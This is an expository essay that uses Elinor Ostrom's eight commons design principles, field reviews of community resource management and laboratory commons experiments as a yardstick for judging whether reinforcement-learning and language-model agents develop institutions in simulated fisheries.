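# Ostrom's commons design principles as a yardstick for what learning agents do

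## Ostrom's eight principles and the agents to be measured by them

A common-pool resource is a natural or man-made system that many people use, that is hard to close to outsiders, and in which whatever one person takes is no longer available to the others. Fishing grounds, pastures, forests, groundwater basins and irrigation canals are the usual examples. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) also included bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers. In *Governing the Commons*, the central study of how communities look after such resources, she found that communities that had kept a shared resource productive for generations had institutions with eight features in common, which she called design principles. An institution, in her sense, is the set of rules a group actually uses, including the rules about who may make, apply and change the others.

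Computer scientists have since built artificial commons in which the users are learning programs. Experiments can help show whether these programs develop anything like the institutions Ostrom found, but only after researchers decide what counts as an institution.

A common-pool resource has two defining properties: keeping people out is difficult, though not impossible, and use is subtractive, meaning that the fish one boat catches are no longer available to others. The second property distinguishes it from a public good such as a weather forecast, which any number of people can use without depleting it. Ostrom also distinguished the stock (the lake and its fish) from the flow of units that people withdraw. A renewable stock lasts as long as average withdrawals don't exceed average replenishment. Users therefore have to both divide the flow and maintain the stock.

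### Five fishers and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulated fishery for language-model agents. A lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Five fishers who start with a full lake can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave double to 100 by the next month.

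If one of them instead takes 20 tons, only 40 tons remain, and these grow to 80. To bring the lake back to 100, the five must again leave 50 tons in the lake, so they can take only 30 between them, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy fisher catches 26 tons instead of 20, the other four catch 16 each instead of 20, and the group's total falls from 100 tons to 90.

Each extra ton caught leaves the group with two fewer tons a month later, but the fisher who took it gains a full ton and bears only a fifth of the loss, 0.4 tons. More generally, if the stock multiplies by *g* and *n* fishers equally share the cut in catch needed to restore it, the taker loses *g*/*n* tons for every extra ton and gains from overfishing whenever *n* is larger than *g*. A sole owner of the lake would bear the whole loss and so would not overfish.

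All five fishers face the same calculation, and the repair may never come. If each takes 15 tons, the lake holds 50 tons in the second month, and fishing at the same rate again empties it. Each fisher ends up with 25 tons, whereas a year of restraint would have brought each of them 120.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this reasoning famous in 1968, in an article in *Science* about a pasture open to all. Each herder gets the full benefit of one more animal and bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought the herders could not prevent this by themselves. Ten years later he named private enterprise and socialism as the only alternatives, and argued that a crowded world needed a coercive power above the users.

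Theorists often model Hardin's story as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In Ostrom's version, two herders earn 10 each if both hold back and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore does better by overgrazing, so both end up with nothing.

Her reply accepted this logic but disputed the habit of treating the model's constraints as if they were fixed in the world. The prisoners in the story cannot change their situation, because they are in jail and the district attorney has set the terms. Fishers and herders can often talk to each other, agree on limits, watch each other and change the arrangement when it works badly. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the point that many of the resources Hardin had in mind were never open to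 all, because bounded communities already governed them with their own rules. In some countries, governments took over village forests on the theory that villagers could not manage them, but lacked the foresters to enforce the new regulations and so produced the open access they had meant to prevent.

Communities do not always succeed, and Ostrom studied failures as well as successes. She limited her cases to scarce, renewable resources, each within a single country and used by between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on it.

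### The eight principles

She did not begin by looking for principles. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, she recalled spending weeks in search of the specific rules that set the long-lived systems apart, and finding none. The rules differed from place to place, and had to, because the places differed. The regularities appeared only at a higher level of generality. In plain words they are these:

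1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows who may take from the resource, and where the resource begins and ends.
2. Rules that fit. Limits on when, where, how and how much to take suit local conditions, and they match what users must contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Collective choice. Most of the people who live under the everyday rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring. The people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to the users.
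5. Graduated sanctions. A user who breaks a rule is likely to face a penalty that depends on the seriousness and context of the offence, usually a light one to begin with. Other users impose it, or officials who answer to them.
6. Conflict resolution. Users and officials can take a dispute quickly and cheaply to a local forum.
7. Recognition of the right to organise. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions.
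8. Nested enterprises. Where the resource is part of a larger system, the users organise all these activities in several layers, with small units inside bigger ones.

Ostrom defined a design principle as a condition that helps to explain why an institution lasted and why generations of people complied with it. She called her list speculative and declined to say that any item was necessary. Other scholars have since tested it against many more cases. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, she also doubted that the irrigators and fishers had the principles consciously in mind, much as a painter may work well without having studied the principles of painting. If the fishers could not have stated the principles, it is unfair to require an artificial agent to represent them.

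The first five principles work together to encourage what Ostrom, following the political scientist Margaret Levi, called quasi-voluntary compliance. People choose to keep a rule as long as they believe that most others keep it too, and the prospect of punishment for cheats sustains that belief. Monitoring lets users see whether others are complying. After a light first penalty, the offender knows that somebody noticed, and everyone else knows that cheating is detected. Clear boundaries ensure that outsiders do not take the fish that users leave uncaught.

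Somebody has to make and enforce the rules, and each task is itself a social dilemma, because a good rule benefits everyone, including those who did not help. According to conventional theory, someone who would not leave a fish in the lake for the common good would not spend an afternoon catching poachers for it either. In the field, part of the answer is that good rules make monitoring easy. Where irrigators take turns, for example, the next in line is already at the gate, waiting for the current user to finish. An artificial commons may or may not make monitoring this easy.

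### Rules about rules

Ostrom sorted rules into three levels. Operational rules govern daily decisions about when, where and how to withdraw units, who watches whom, and what happens to offenders. Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change operational rules. Constitutional rules determine who may take part and how the group draws up its collective-choice rules. On the lake, "no more than 10 tons a month" is an operational rule, "a majority at the monthly meeting may change the limit" is a collective-choice rule, and "every household that has fished here for five years has a vote" is a constitutional rule.

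People change the rules at one level while holding those at a deeper level fixed, and the deeper rules usually take more time and effort to change. Communities that govern themselves move back and forth between the levels. For example, people may fish under a catch limit, find that it is too high, and meet to lower it. People without the authority to do this live in what Ostrom called a single-tier world, where someone else has set the structure of their problem and they can only choose strategies within it.

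A program in a simulated fishery can fish more or less, and perhaps obstruct its neighbours, but it can take part in making rules only if the designer has provided a way to propose and adopt them. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes models in which agents propose changes to the wording of a rule, for instance from "may" to "must not", and choose among the proposals collectively based on past payoffs.

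### Habits, norms and rules

*A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995), later a chapter of Ostrom's *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005), examines how rules are worded. It divides institutional statements into up to five parts: whom the statement covers, whether it contains a "must", "must not" or "may", what action or outcome it concerns, when and where it applies, and what follows a breach. The number of parts present determines the kind of statement.

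"Fishers take 10 tons a month from the lake" describes a shared strategy, a habit that each fisher finds sensible given what the others do. "Fishers must take no more than 10 tons a month" is a norm. Adding "or else they lose the next month's catch" gives the statement the form of a rule.

It has only the form of a rule, because the words "or else" are not enough to make one. Crawford and Ostrom held that a penalty is real only if the group chose it by a collective decision. Another norm or rule must also change what somebody may do after a breach, so that confiscating a catch, normally forbidden, becomes permitted or required. Somebody must also have the task of monitoring, though this need not involve a government. Ostrom had earlier set a similar standard, that something should be called a rule only if most of those whose strategies it affects know of it and expect others to monitor behavior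 and punish breaches.

One of their examples bears directly on learning agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, let mutual cooperation pay *c* per round and mutual defection *d*, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0, with 1 > *c* > *d* > 0. Suppose both players follow the grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good. If they expect *t* further rounds and do not discount them, cooperation holds when

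*c* + *tc* > 1 + *td*, that is, when *t* > (1 − *c*)/(*c* − *d*).

With *c* at 0.6 and *d* at 0.2, anything more than one further round is enough. To an onlooker, this looks like a community with a law and a severe penalty. Crawford and Ostrom classed it as only a shared strategy, because nobody is under an obligation or has agreed on a punishment. Each player defects after a defection because it is then prudent to do so.

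Norms enter the same mathematics as changes in payoffs. Let *I* be the sum of the satisfaction a player takes in keeping the norm and the guilt that follows from breaking it. Once *I* exceeds 1 − *c*, the temptation to defect on a cooperator, both players cooperate without any policing. With the numbers above, *I* must be greater than 0.4. A rule adds a fine *f*, along with a monitor and a sanctioner who may or may not do their jobs. If *E* stands for what the approval and disapproval of others are worth to the player, *p* for the chance that the monitor watches and *q* for the chance that the sanctioner acts, steady cooperation requires

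*I* + *pE* + *qf* > 1 − *c*,

and it also requires a monitor whose own sense of duty outweighs the cost of watching, unless *I* is large enough to do all the work. A monitor who earns a reward only for catching offenders will not do, since such a monitor has least reason to watch when everyone is behaving. So a fine, however large, has no effect where nobody has a motive to detect the offence or to collect.

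### Two kinds of learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step it observes part of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It learns a policy, which maps what it observes to an action or to a probability for each action. Actions become more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and less likely otherwise. Because rewards can come late, the program adds up future rewards, usually giving later ones less weight through a discount factor between 0 and 1.

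A Markov game extends this to several agents in one changing environment. The designer specifies the environment's possible states, the actions open to each agent, what each agent can observe and what earns reward. The designer also writes a transition rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the present state and all the agents' actions. The game is called "Markov" because this rule doesn't depend on earlier events, except those recorded in the present state.

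The lake can be modeled as a simple Markov game. The state is the stock *s*, an action is a number of tons to take, and an agent's reward is its catch. If the five together take *H* tons, the next state is the smaller of 100 and 2(*s* − *H*), with collapse below 5. An agent's reward leaves out the losses its catch causes the other four. The discount factor slightly weakens the incentive for restraint, because it shrinks even the 0.4 tons that the greedy fisher would lose next month. Ostrom observed that people in the long-lived systems gave the future great weight because they expected their grandchildren to inherit the land, whereas a program's designer chooses how much weight it gives the future.

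Each agent learns while the others are learning, so what worked last week may fail this week because the neighbours have changed. An agent that learns only from its catch has no pride or guilt, so *I* is zero unless the designer writes something like it into the reward. Such an agent can be held back only by the state of the lake or by what the other agents do to it.

A language-model agent instead gets its policy from a large language model, which reads a text description of the situation and writes a decision, and often messages to the other agents too. Piatti and colleagues use the same formal frame, describing their fishery as a Markov game with partial observation in which the agents talk between harvests. But before the model makes any decision about the fishery, it has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including writing about fishing quotas and village meetings,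 sermons on greed and, very probably, summaries of Hardin and Ostrom.

If five language-model agents agree on 10 tons each in the first month, they may have worked it out from the numbers, or they may be repeating what people do in similar stories from their training data. Piatti and colleagues worded their instructions to avoid nudging the agents towards either cooperation or greed. This limits the experimenter's influence but cannot remove what the model learned in training. For these agents, then, "emergence" can only mean that a practice appeared without anyone supplying it in the experiment. A reinforcement learner that starts from random behaviour has not learned from human stories, so any practice it develops is learned by playing the game.

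### When agents have learned a principle

When five reinforcement learners end up fishing in five separate parts of a lake, the result resembles Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, but it can have other causes. If each agent stays where it is because moving takes time, and would do so even if the other four disappeared, there is no institution. Alternatively, one agent may attack any that come near, as many simulated commons allow, and the others may have learned to keep away. The separation then comes from a strategy and a sensible response to it, similar to the grim trigger.

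The agents' behavior looks, at least outwardly, like a norm if those with nothing at stake in a stretch of water also punish trespassers there, even though this leaves them somewhat worse off, while leaving its usual occupant alone, and if they treat a newcomer the same way. To have a rule, the group would also need to have decided what happens to trespassers and assigned some members to enforce that decision.

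Observing the finished behaviour will rarely distinguish these cases. An experimenter has to intervene, for example by removing the aggressive agent, adding a stranger or hiding the agents from one another, and see whether the boundaries change. A reasonable minimum for saying that agents have learned a principle is that the practice holds across the group, agents other than the immediate victim respond to departures from it, and behaviour changes when the experimenter removes that response. Monitoring and graduated sanctions require more, because both presuppose a rule that someone can break. Attacking an agent that has broken no rule is aggression rather than a sanction, even if the attacks escalate. Collective choice requires still more, because the agents must change a rule and then follow the new version.

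Crawford and Ostrom modelled "must" as a change in payoffs, so inferring obligation from incentives and conduct does not hold machines to a looser standard, even if a program that adds up rewards has no notion of obligation. The agents also don't need to be able to put the practice into words. In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Crawford and Ostrom allow that knowledge of institutions often becomes habit, which people follow without being able to state it. The requirement that is hard to meet is common knowledge, where everyone knows the rule and knows that the others know it. With agents that have no language, an experimenter can show that each one's conduct depends on how the others are likely to react, but probably not much more.

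Agents that do have language raise the opposite worry, that they can write a good quota and then ignore it. Ostrom separated working rules, which people use, monitor and enforce, from formal laws, which may exist only as text. An agreement in a chat log is a working rule only if the agents' later harvests, checks and penalties follow it.

With this test in hand, an experiment on any one principle can support three quite different findings.

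The principle may emerge, meaning that the agents develop the practice themselves. The environment gives them the means, but nobody has built the practice in or rewarded it directly. If they have the means and don't develop it, that is evidence about the agents, or at least about how they learn.

The agents may use a principle once the experimenter supplies it, such as a public record of catches or an automatic fine. If overfishing drops after the experimenter introduces the fine, this shows that the agents respond to enforcement, but not that they would ever have created it. The dilemmas of making and policing rules arise when agents have to set up enforcement themselves.

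The environment may also be unable to express the principle. Agents that can only move and fish cannot hold a vote, so their failure to hold one is uninformative. The same limitation can give agents credit they did not earn. On a lake with no government, nobody challenges the fishers' right to organise, so the seventh principle holds even though the agents did nothing to secure it.

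## What field studies say about the principles

Ostrom drew her principles from other people's fieldwork. In the late 1980s she and her colleagues collected case studies by historians, anthropologists, engineers and economists, and coded them in a common database. Her successful cases were places where the users had devised, applied and policed their own rules, and where both the rules and the resource had lasted. They were mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest institution was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

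This choice partly determines the result, because if a case counts as a success only where users make and police the rules, the successes are bound to have collective choice and monitoring. Much of the argument therefore rests on the failures, where people wasted their earnings competing for the resource, fought over it or depleted it. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom explained that she checked whether the failures had the same principles, since principles found in both groups could not distinguish successes from failures. She placed a few institutions that worked but looked fragile between the two groups. She did not know what the long-lived communities had been like before they had rules, so their histories cannot show whether a resource recovered as its users adopted a principle.

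### Fishing spots, canals and forests

In the early 1970s, the roughly 100 inshore fishers at Alanya, Turkey, fought over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the competition raised everyone's costs. Members of the local cooperative, about half of the fishers, then experimented for more than ten years. Ostrom drew on fieldwork by Fikret Berkes to describe the system they arrived at.

Each September the fishers list everyone with a licence, whether or not they belong to the cooperative, and all the usable fishing spots. The spots are far enough apart that a net at one does not block the fish heading for the next. The fishers draw lots for starting places. Each boat then moves one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day from then until May, so all of them have an equal chance at stocks that migrate along the coast.

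The fishers enforce the rotation themselves, without paid guards. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will arrive early and notice an intruder, and the others will back that fisher because their own turn is coming. The fishers have settled the few breaches at the coffeehouse. Every year they deposit the signed list with the mayor and the local gendarme, and cooperative officials can point to a national law that gives them authority over local arrangements. So the system has rules that fit the place, monitoring by users, a cheap forum for disputes and some recognition from the state. But it does not limit the number of boats or the total catch, and later in the book Ostrom classed Alanya as fragile.

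About 20,000 small farmers on the irrigated plain around Valencia, Spain, belong to ten largely self-governing irrigation communities. They take disputes to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that dates from the Middle Ages. Farmers almost always obey its decisions, according to a short teaching text, 1cademy's *Valencia's Water Court for Resource Management*.

A farmer in one of the Spanish irrigation systems could sometimes save a whole crop in a dry season by stealing water. But Ostrom found that fines in all her long-lived cases rarely exceeded a small fraction of what the offender stood to gain, and that guards seldom came from outside. This puzzled her, because she had studied police departments for 15 years and knew the standard economics of crime, in which the expected penalty has to outweigh the gain. If stolen water is worth 100 and the fine is 10, a thief who is certain to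 be caught still gains 90. She concluded that the first fine works mainly as information.

Ostrom saw graduated sanctions in a Nepali village in the 1990s. A farmer who broke the irrigation rules first got a verbal warning. If the farmer ignored it, and three adult members agreed on the breach, they could take one of the farmer's cows and keep it in an enclosure in the middle of the village, where everyone knew whose it was. The village council gave away the milk until the owner paid a modest fee.

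Ambika Gautam and Ganesh Shivakoti came closer to a controlled comparison by studying the forests of two other places in Nepal, Jyalachitti and Dhulikhel. The forests lie in the same ecological zone and serve people of similar means. Jyalachitti was badly degraded in the 1960s, when it was a national forest. In 1992 the government handed it to a group of users, who wrote their own rules, hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. The forest grew back considerably. Dhulikhel remained a government forest. Local authorities paid the guards, the users had no way to influence the rules, and a total ban on harvesting ignored the custom of gathering fallen twigs and leaf litter. Few people complied, and the forest was getting worse. The two forests differ on so many principles that nobody can tell which ones mattered.

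### Seventy-seven cases, one principle at a time

Researchers need many cases to assess the principles separately. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers 91 studies, published after Ostrom's book, that explicitly or implicitly tested the principles. It rates each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), with an average of 3.73. The 46 detailed case studies were more supportive, averaging 3.85, than the nine purely theoretical studies, which averaged 2.33.

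The more informative part of the review covers 77 individual cases. For each one, the reviewers recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present or absent, leaving a blank where the original author was silent or unclear. They also split three of the principles in two because each contained two separate conditions. For example, a community can know exactly who its members are but have no clear boundary for its forest. Its limits on use can suit the local ecology but still give most of the water to people who do none of the digging. It can also have guards who are not accountable to anyone in the village.

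The table is calculated from the published counts. The last column shows phi, a measure of association that is 0 when a principle and success are unrelated and 1 when they always go together.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 0.74 |
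| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 0.69 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.63 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 0.59 |
| Collective choice | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 0.47 |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 0.43 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.40 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 0.31 |
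| Recognition of the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 0.26 |

Every association is positive, and all are statistically significant at the 5% level except the one for nested enterprises, which narrowly misses. Each row rests on a different subset of the cases, from 63 for user boundaries down to 22 for proportional benefits, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is harder to dismiss. Success is much more strongly associated with whom the monitors answer to than with whether the community belongs to a larger organisation. Having monitors at all is a weaker sign of success than having accountable ones.

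In their final list, Cox and colleagues kept the first two splits but divided monitoring differently, into watching the users and watching the resource. Fishers need to watch the stock to know whether they are catching too much, and one another's catches to know who is taking the most. A simulated commons may give its agents only one of these kinds of information, so the yardstick should include the distinction.

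### Principles in combination

Testing the principles separately is risky if they work only together. A boundary and a patrol, for example, may each be worthless without the other. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) recoded 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries), with a team of three coders for each case. They also defined success more strictly, requiring a community to be free of serious conflict and distrust as well as of ecological decline. Of the 69 cases, 39 qualified.

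Communities with more of the principles succeeded more often. With the split principles counted separately, for a total of 11, successful communities had 8.7 on average and unsuccessful ones had 4.3. Among cases with fewer than six principles, 30% of irrigation systems and 20% of forests succeeded, but no fisheries did. Baggio and colleagues write that every case with 10 or 11 principles succeeded, but their breakdown by resource gives success rates above nine principles of 86% for irrigation and 83% for forests.

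Qualitative comparative analysis treats each case as a row of yes-or-no answers and identifies the shortest combinations that produce success. If one community succeeds with principles A, B and C, and another succeeds with A and B but not C, then C drops out, leaving A and B. Applied to the 27 cases with no missing answers, the method produced four combinations. Most included clear resource boundaries, proportional benefits, accountable monitors and conflict resolution, along with five or six other principles. One of the four did not need collective choice, and another did not need graduated sanctions.

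Twenty-seven cases are very few for this purpose, because 11 yes-or-no answers can combine in 2,048 ways. To test how much the missing data mattered, Baggio and colleagues ran the analysis twice more on all the cases, first counting every principle with missing data as absent and then as present. The recipes changed, and the researchers warned against treating any of them as general. Two findings were more stable. Rules that fit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions were common among the successes and rare among the failures, for forests, canals and fisheries alike. The importance of other principles seemed to depend on the resource, with clear membership mattering more for mobile resources such as tuna, and monitoring for those that stay in place, such as trees or water in a canal.

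The two reviews disagree about graduated sanctions. Baggio and colleagues ranked them alongside fit and proportionality as the most important contributors to success, whereas they came eighth out of 11 in the counts by Cox and colleagues. Since Baggio and colleagues recoded cases from the earlier review, the difference must come from the coding, the definition of success or the method. They also could not establish whether sanctions were graduated in 21 of their 69 cases, including 12 of the 20 fisheries.

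### Enforcement and the state of forests

In *Local Enforcement and Better Forests*, Gibson, Williams and Ostrom (2005) argued that a group's rules will not hold unless somebody regularly checks on people and penalises offenders, whether the group adopted the rules because of trust, small numbers, dependence on the forest or something else. Their data came from an international research programme that had covered 178 groups of forest users, with every team using the same forms.

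An earlier conference version by Gibson, Williams and Ostrom includes the counts. The researchers asked how often each group enforced its rules, from never to all year round, and how the users thought the forest's condition had changed. Of the 138 groups with enough data, 93 either enforced their rules frequently and reported a better forest or enforced them sporadically and reported a worse one. The pattern held whether members did a lot or a little together in the forest, and whether or not they depended heavily on it.

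This is good evidence that enforcement matters, but the word "necessary" is too strong. At least 20 of the 138 groups had only sporadic enforcement but still reported a forest in the better category. Among groups with a formal organisation, enforcement made no statistically significant difference. It was also not significant when Gibson and colleagues put all the factors into one regression, although only 71 groups had enough data to be included.

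They also admitted that they could not tell whether the rules had improved the forests or the forests had shaped the rules. Two studies of Indian forests that Cox and colleagues discuss illustrate the problem. In one, in the Kumaon Himalaya, forests were in better condition where villages employed a guard for more months of the year. In the other, which covered 95 community forests, those with a guard were in worse condition. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre, who wrote the second study, thought that villagers hire guards when their forest is already in poor condition.

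Later work links enforcement to rule-making. Andersson, Benavides and León (2014), in *Institutional diversity and local forest governance*, studied 200 forest-using communities in Bolivia and found that forests did better when local people did more of the governing themselves, including rule-making, monitoring and sanctioning. They also found support for the idea that several different arrangements can sustain a forest. *Drivers of compliance monitoring in forest commons*, an analysis of 177 groups and 15 possible influences, indicates that users are most likely to organise monitoring where local groups designed the rules. If designing the rules leads people to monitor them, an experimenter who gives agents a finished rule may also remove one of the reasons people have for policing it.

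### Regularities, not a blueprint

All of this evidence is correlational, and it comes from places that somebody chose to write about. The reviews do include failures, which is better than studying survivors alone. Still, researchers are less likely to have studied a community that adopted all eight principles and fell apart within five years than one that lasted for centuries. If many such failures went unstudied, the success rates in the table would be too high.

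The principles are also hard to code. Three communities in Maharashtra, in India, all had graduated penalties on paper, but only one strictly applied them, and only that one managed its forest well. A coder who relied on the written rules would have recorded the principle as present in all three, including the two that failed. Boundaries are hard to code for a different reason. Herders in the Sahel share overlapping zones and negotiate access as the rains shift, so a coder may record "no clear boundary" even though everyone involved knows who has priority. Ostrom answered that a boundary can be clear without being rigid. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder to say what would count as lacking a clear boundary.

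Other critics accept the principles but object that the list omits market access, population and group size. In a study of 48 irrigation communities in southern India, those with closer ties to towns and markets cooperated less. Reefs near markets in Papua New Guinea were more likely to be overfished. An outside market can make people less dependent on the resource, and so less concerned about its future. Some scholars see the institutions as a product of trust, so both the principles and the good outcome might come from a community whose members already need one another. Cox and colleagues accepted that the list is incomplete, but held that this did not weaken the support they had found for the principles on it.

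In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom replied that variables such as group size help to explain whether people manage to organise at all, while the principles were meant to explain why some of the resulting institutions last. Her reply is less convincing for markets, which can reach a village long after it has organised and weaken an arrangement that used to work.

The political scientist Oran Young raised a more basic objection, that principles stated as universal should hold in every case. Ostrom had declined from the start to call any of them necessary. She claimed only that meeting most of the principles raises a group's chances of surviving shocks, and that a group that meets none can expect to fail fairly soon. Cox and colleagues also favoured a probabilistic reading. Ostrom warned planners against building one standard project out of the list, which would violate the principle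 that rules should fit local conditions. She preferred to turn the principles into questions for the people involved, such as who is monitoring the system and whether they have good reason to do it.

An experimenter judging a society of learning agents has to measure the state of the lake separately from the agents' institutions. Agents that keep the lake full without graduated sanctions have not failed, and four of the 16 communities without such sanctions also succeeded. In the counts of Cox and colleagues, fit with local conditions is the only principle that no successful community lacked, and only five cases were without it. A score out of eight would also mislead, because it would give equal weight to accountable monitors, which have strong support in the field, and nested enterprises, which have much less. Successful communities usually have many principles at once, so if an experimenter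 gives agents only one and sees no improvement, the result may show only that the principle does little by itself.

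## What people do in laboratory commons

In laboratory experiments, people play a commons game for money, then play it again after the experimenter has changed one feature. The experimenter can thereby test changes that nobody could make in the field, such as taking the guards away from half the villages in a valley to see whether the forests suffer. The games are also close to the ones that researchers give to artificial agents. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated environments that either people or learning programs can enter. Researchers can use what the programs learn to predict how people will behave, and can use people's behavior to see where the programs need changing.

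### Eight players and two markets

The classic experiments took place at Indiana University. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) asked whether people keep agreements that nobody outside the group enforces. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who thought they would not. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes the design and results of the whole series.

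Eight people sit at computers and cannot talk to each other. In each of 20 to 30 rounds, everyone receives tokens, 10 in one version of the game and 25 in the other, and divides them between two markets. The first pays a fixed 5 cents a token. The second is the commons, though the experimenters never mentioned fish or timber. If the group puts *X* tokens into the commons, it yields 23*X* − 0.25*X*² units worth a cent each, which the players share in proportion to what they put in. A token in the commons therefore earns 23 − 0.25*X* cents. That is 14 cents when the group puts in 36 tokens, 7 cents at 64, and 5 cents, the same as in the first market, at 72.

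The group does best at 36 tokens, an average of 4.5 each, where it earns 324 cents more per round than it would from wages alone. But if one player adds another token, that player earns about 12.6 cents from it, well above the wage, and the other seven combined lose about 7.9 cents. Players therefore have a reason to keep adding tokens until everyone has put in 8. At that point nobody can gain by changing alone, which makes it the game's Nash equilibrium, and the group's surplus over wages has fallen to 128 cents, or 40% of the best possible. Because nothing carries over from one round to the next, overuse lowers the players' earnings but cannot destroy this commons as it could the lake.

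Standard theory predicts that eight players will put a total of 64 tokens into the commons each round, whether they have 10 tokens each or 25. Groups with 10 tokens each came close to this prediction, earning 37% of the maximum surplus. Groups with 25 tokens each earned −3%, slightly less than if they had ignored the commons. With 200 tokens between them, these groups could invest far beyond the point where the commons pays less than the wage, although that alone doesn't explain why they did. Few individuals in either version put in the predicted 8 tokens. Players added tokens while returns were good, pulled back when returns dropped, and then started adding again.

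Peter Deadman reproduced this pulsing in 1997 with artificial agents that followed hand-written rules of thumb modelled on the players' own. His agents also did much worse with 25 tokens than with 10. Because they did not learn, the result is little evidence about learning, but it shows that this kind of overuse can happen without greed or a plan.

### Talk, fines and covenants

In the next version, the players made decisions for ten rounds without talking, then met face to face before every later round to discuss what to do. They still decided in private, and afterwards they learned only the group's total. Standard theory predicts that the talk would change nothing, because players could break their promises without penalty.

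The 10-token groups earned nearly the whole surplus. Players worked out the best joint plan, promised to follow it, and exceeded the agreed amount on only 19 of 368 occasions. When someone broke the agreement, the others scolded the culprit without knowing who it was. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make that player comply again.

Talk helped less in the 25-token version, where one cheat can do more damage. Suppose the other seven players keep to 4.5 tokens. A cheat with 10 tokens can put in all of them, which cuts each of the others' surplus for the round from 40.5 cents to about 34. A cheat with 25 tokens does best by putting in about 20, and that leaves the others with about 23 cents each. (These are the amounts on the screen. The experimenters paid out half of them in the 25-token version, to keep earnings similar.)

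The experimenters then gave silent 25-token groups a way to punish each other. Everyone's investments were now visible, and a player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from somebody else. Theory predicts that nobody will pay, because punishing is itself a social dilemma. Players paid readily, especially when the fee was low or the fine was large relative to the fee. Most of the fines fell on heavy investors, but some fell on light investors, apparently because players who had been fined guessed who was responsible and retaliated. The surplus rose to 39% of the maximum, but the fees and fines used up the gain. Groups that could hold one discussion before the fining began did much better.

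In the last version, players with experience of the earlier games came back for what Ostrom called a constitutional convention. They could decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how much each person should invest. Four of the six groups reached an agreement, with fines between 10 cents and a dollar.

| What players could do | Tokens each | Share of the best surplus | Breaches of the agreement |
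|---|---|---|---|
| Invest only | 10 | 37% | |
| Invest only | 25 | −3% | |
| Talk before every round | 10 | nearly 100% | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine one another, no talk | 25 | 39%, with no gain after costs | |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85%, or 69% after costs | |
| Choose their own limit and fines: four groups that agreed | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Choose their own limit and fines: two groups that did not | 25 | 56% | 42% |

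The 93% is the most striking figure in the table and the hardest to interpret. The experimenters did not randomly assign groups to agree or disagree, so the four that reached a covenant may have contained more cooperative people. All six groups also had more practice than those in the other rows. *Covenants with and without a Sword* better supports the narrower claim that people who can talk will keep an agreement in a game where they could profit by breaking it.

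*Institutional endogeneity and third-party punishment in social dilemmas* describes an experiment designed to deal with this kind of self-selection. Some groups voted on whether to have sanctions, while the experimenter imposed sanctions on others. People responded more strongly to punishment that their group had chosen, so milder penalties could sustain the same level of cooperation. Overall efficiency was the same in both settings, however, because there was more punishment under imposed sanctions, which kept cooperation high there too.

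Ostrom also noticed that players did not use the grim trigger, in which one breach ends cooperation permanently. After a breach they complained, or paid to fine the offender, and went on cooperating. The threat of permanent collapse therefore cannot explain why they kept their promises, and it should not have worked anyway in a game with a known end. In Crawford and Ostrom's notation, *I* is the sum of pride in keeping a norm and guilt at breaking it, and it must have been well above zero for most players. This matters for anyone who gives the same game to machines, as researchers have since done with language models.

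### A commons that grows back

Typing a single number into a computer captures little of what fishing involves. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment closer to the grid worlds used in reinforcement learning. Five people move figures around a grid of 29 by 29 cells with the arrow keys and press the space bar to collect tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens grow back at a rate that depends on how many remain nearby. A group that grabs everything collects little more than the 210 tokens it started with and has an empty grid for the rest of the four-minute period. With ideal timing, it could collect about 665 by keeping the grid half full for most of the period and clearing it at the end.

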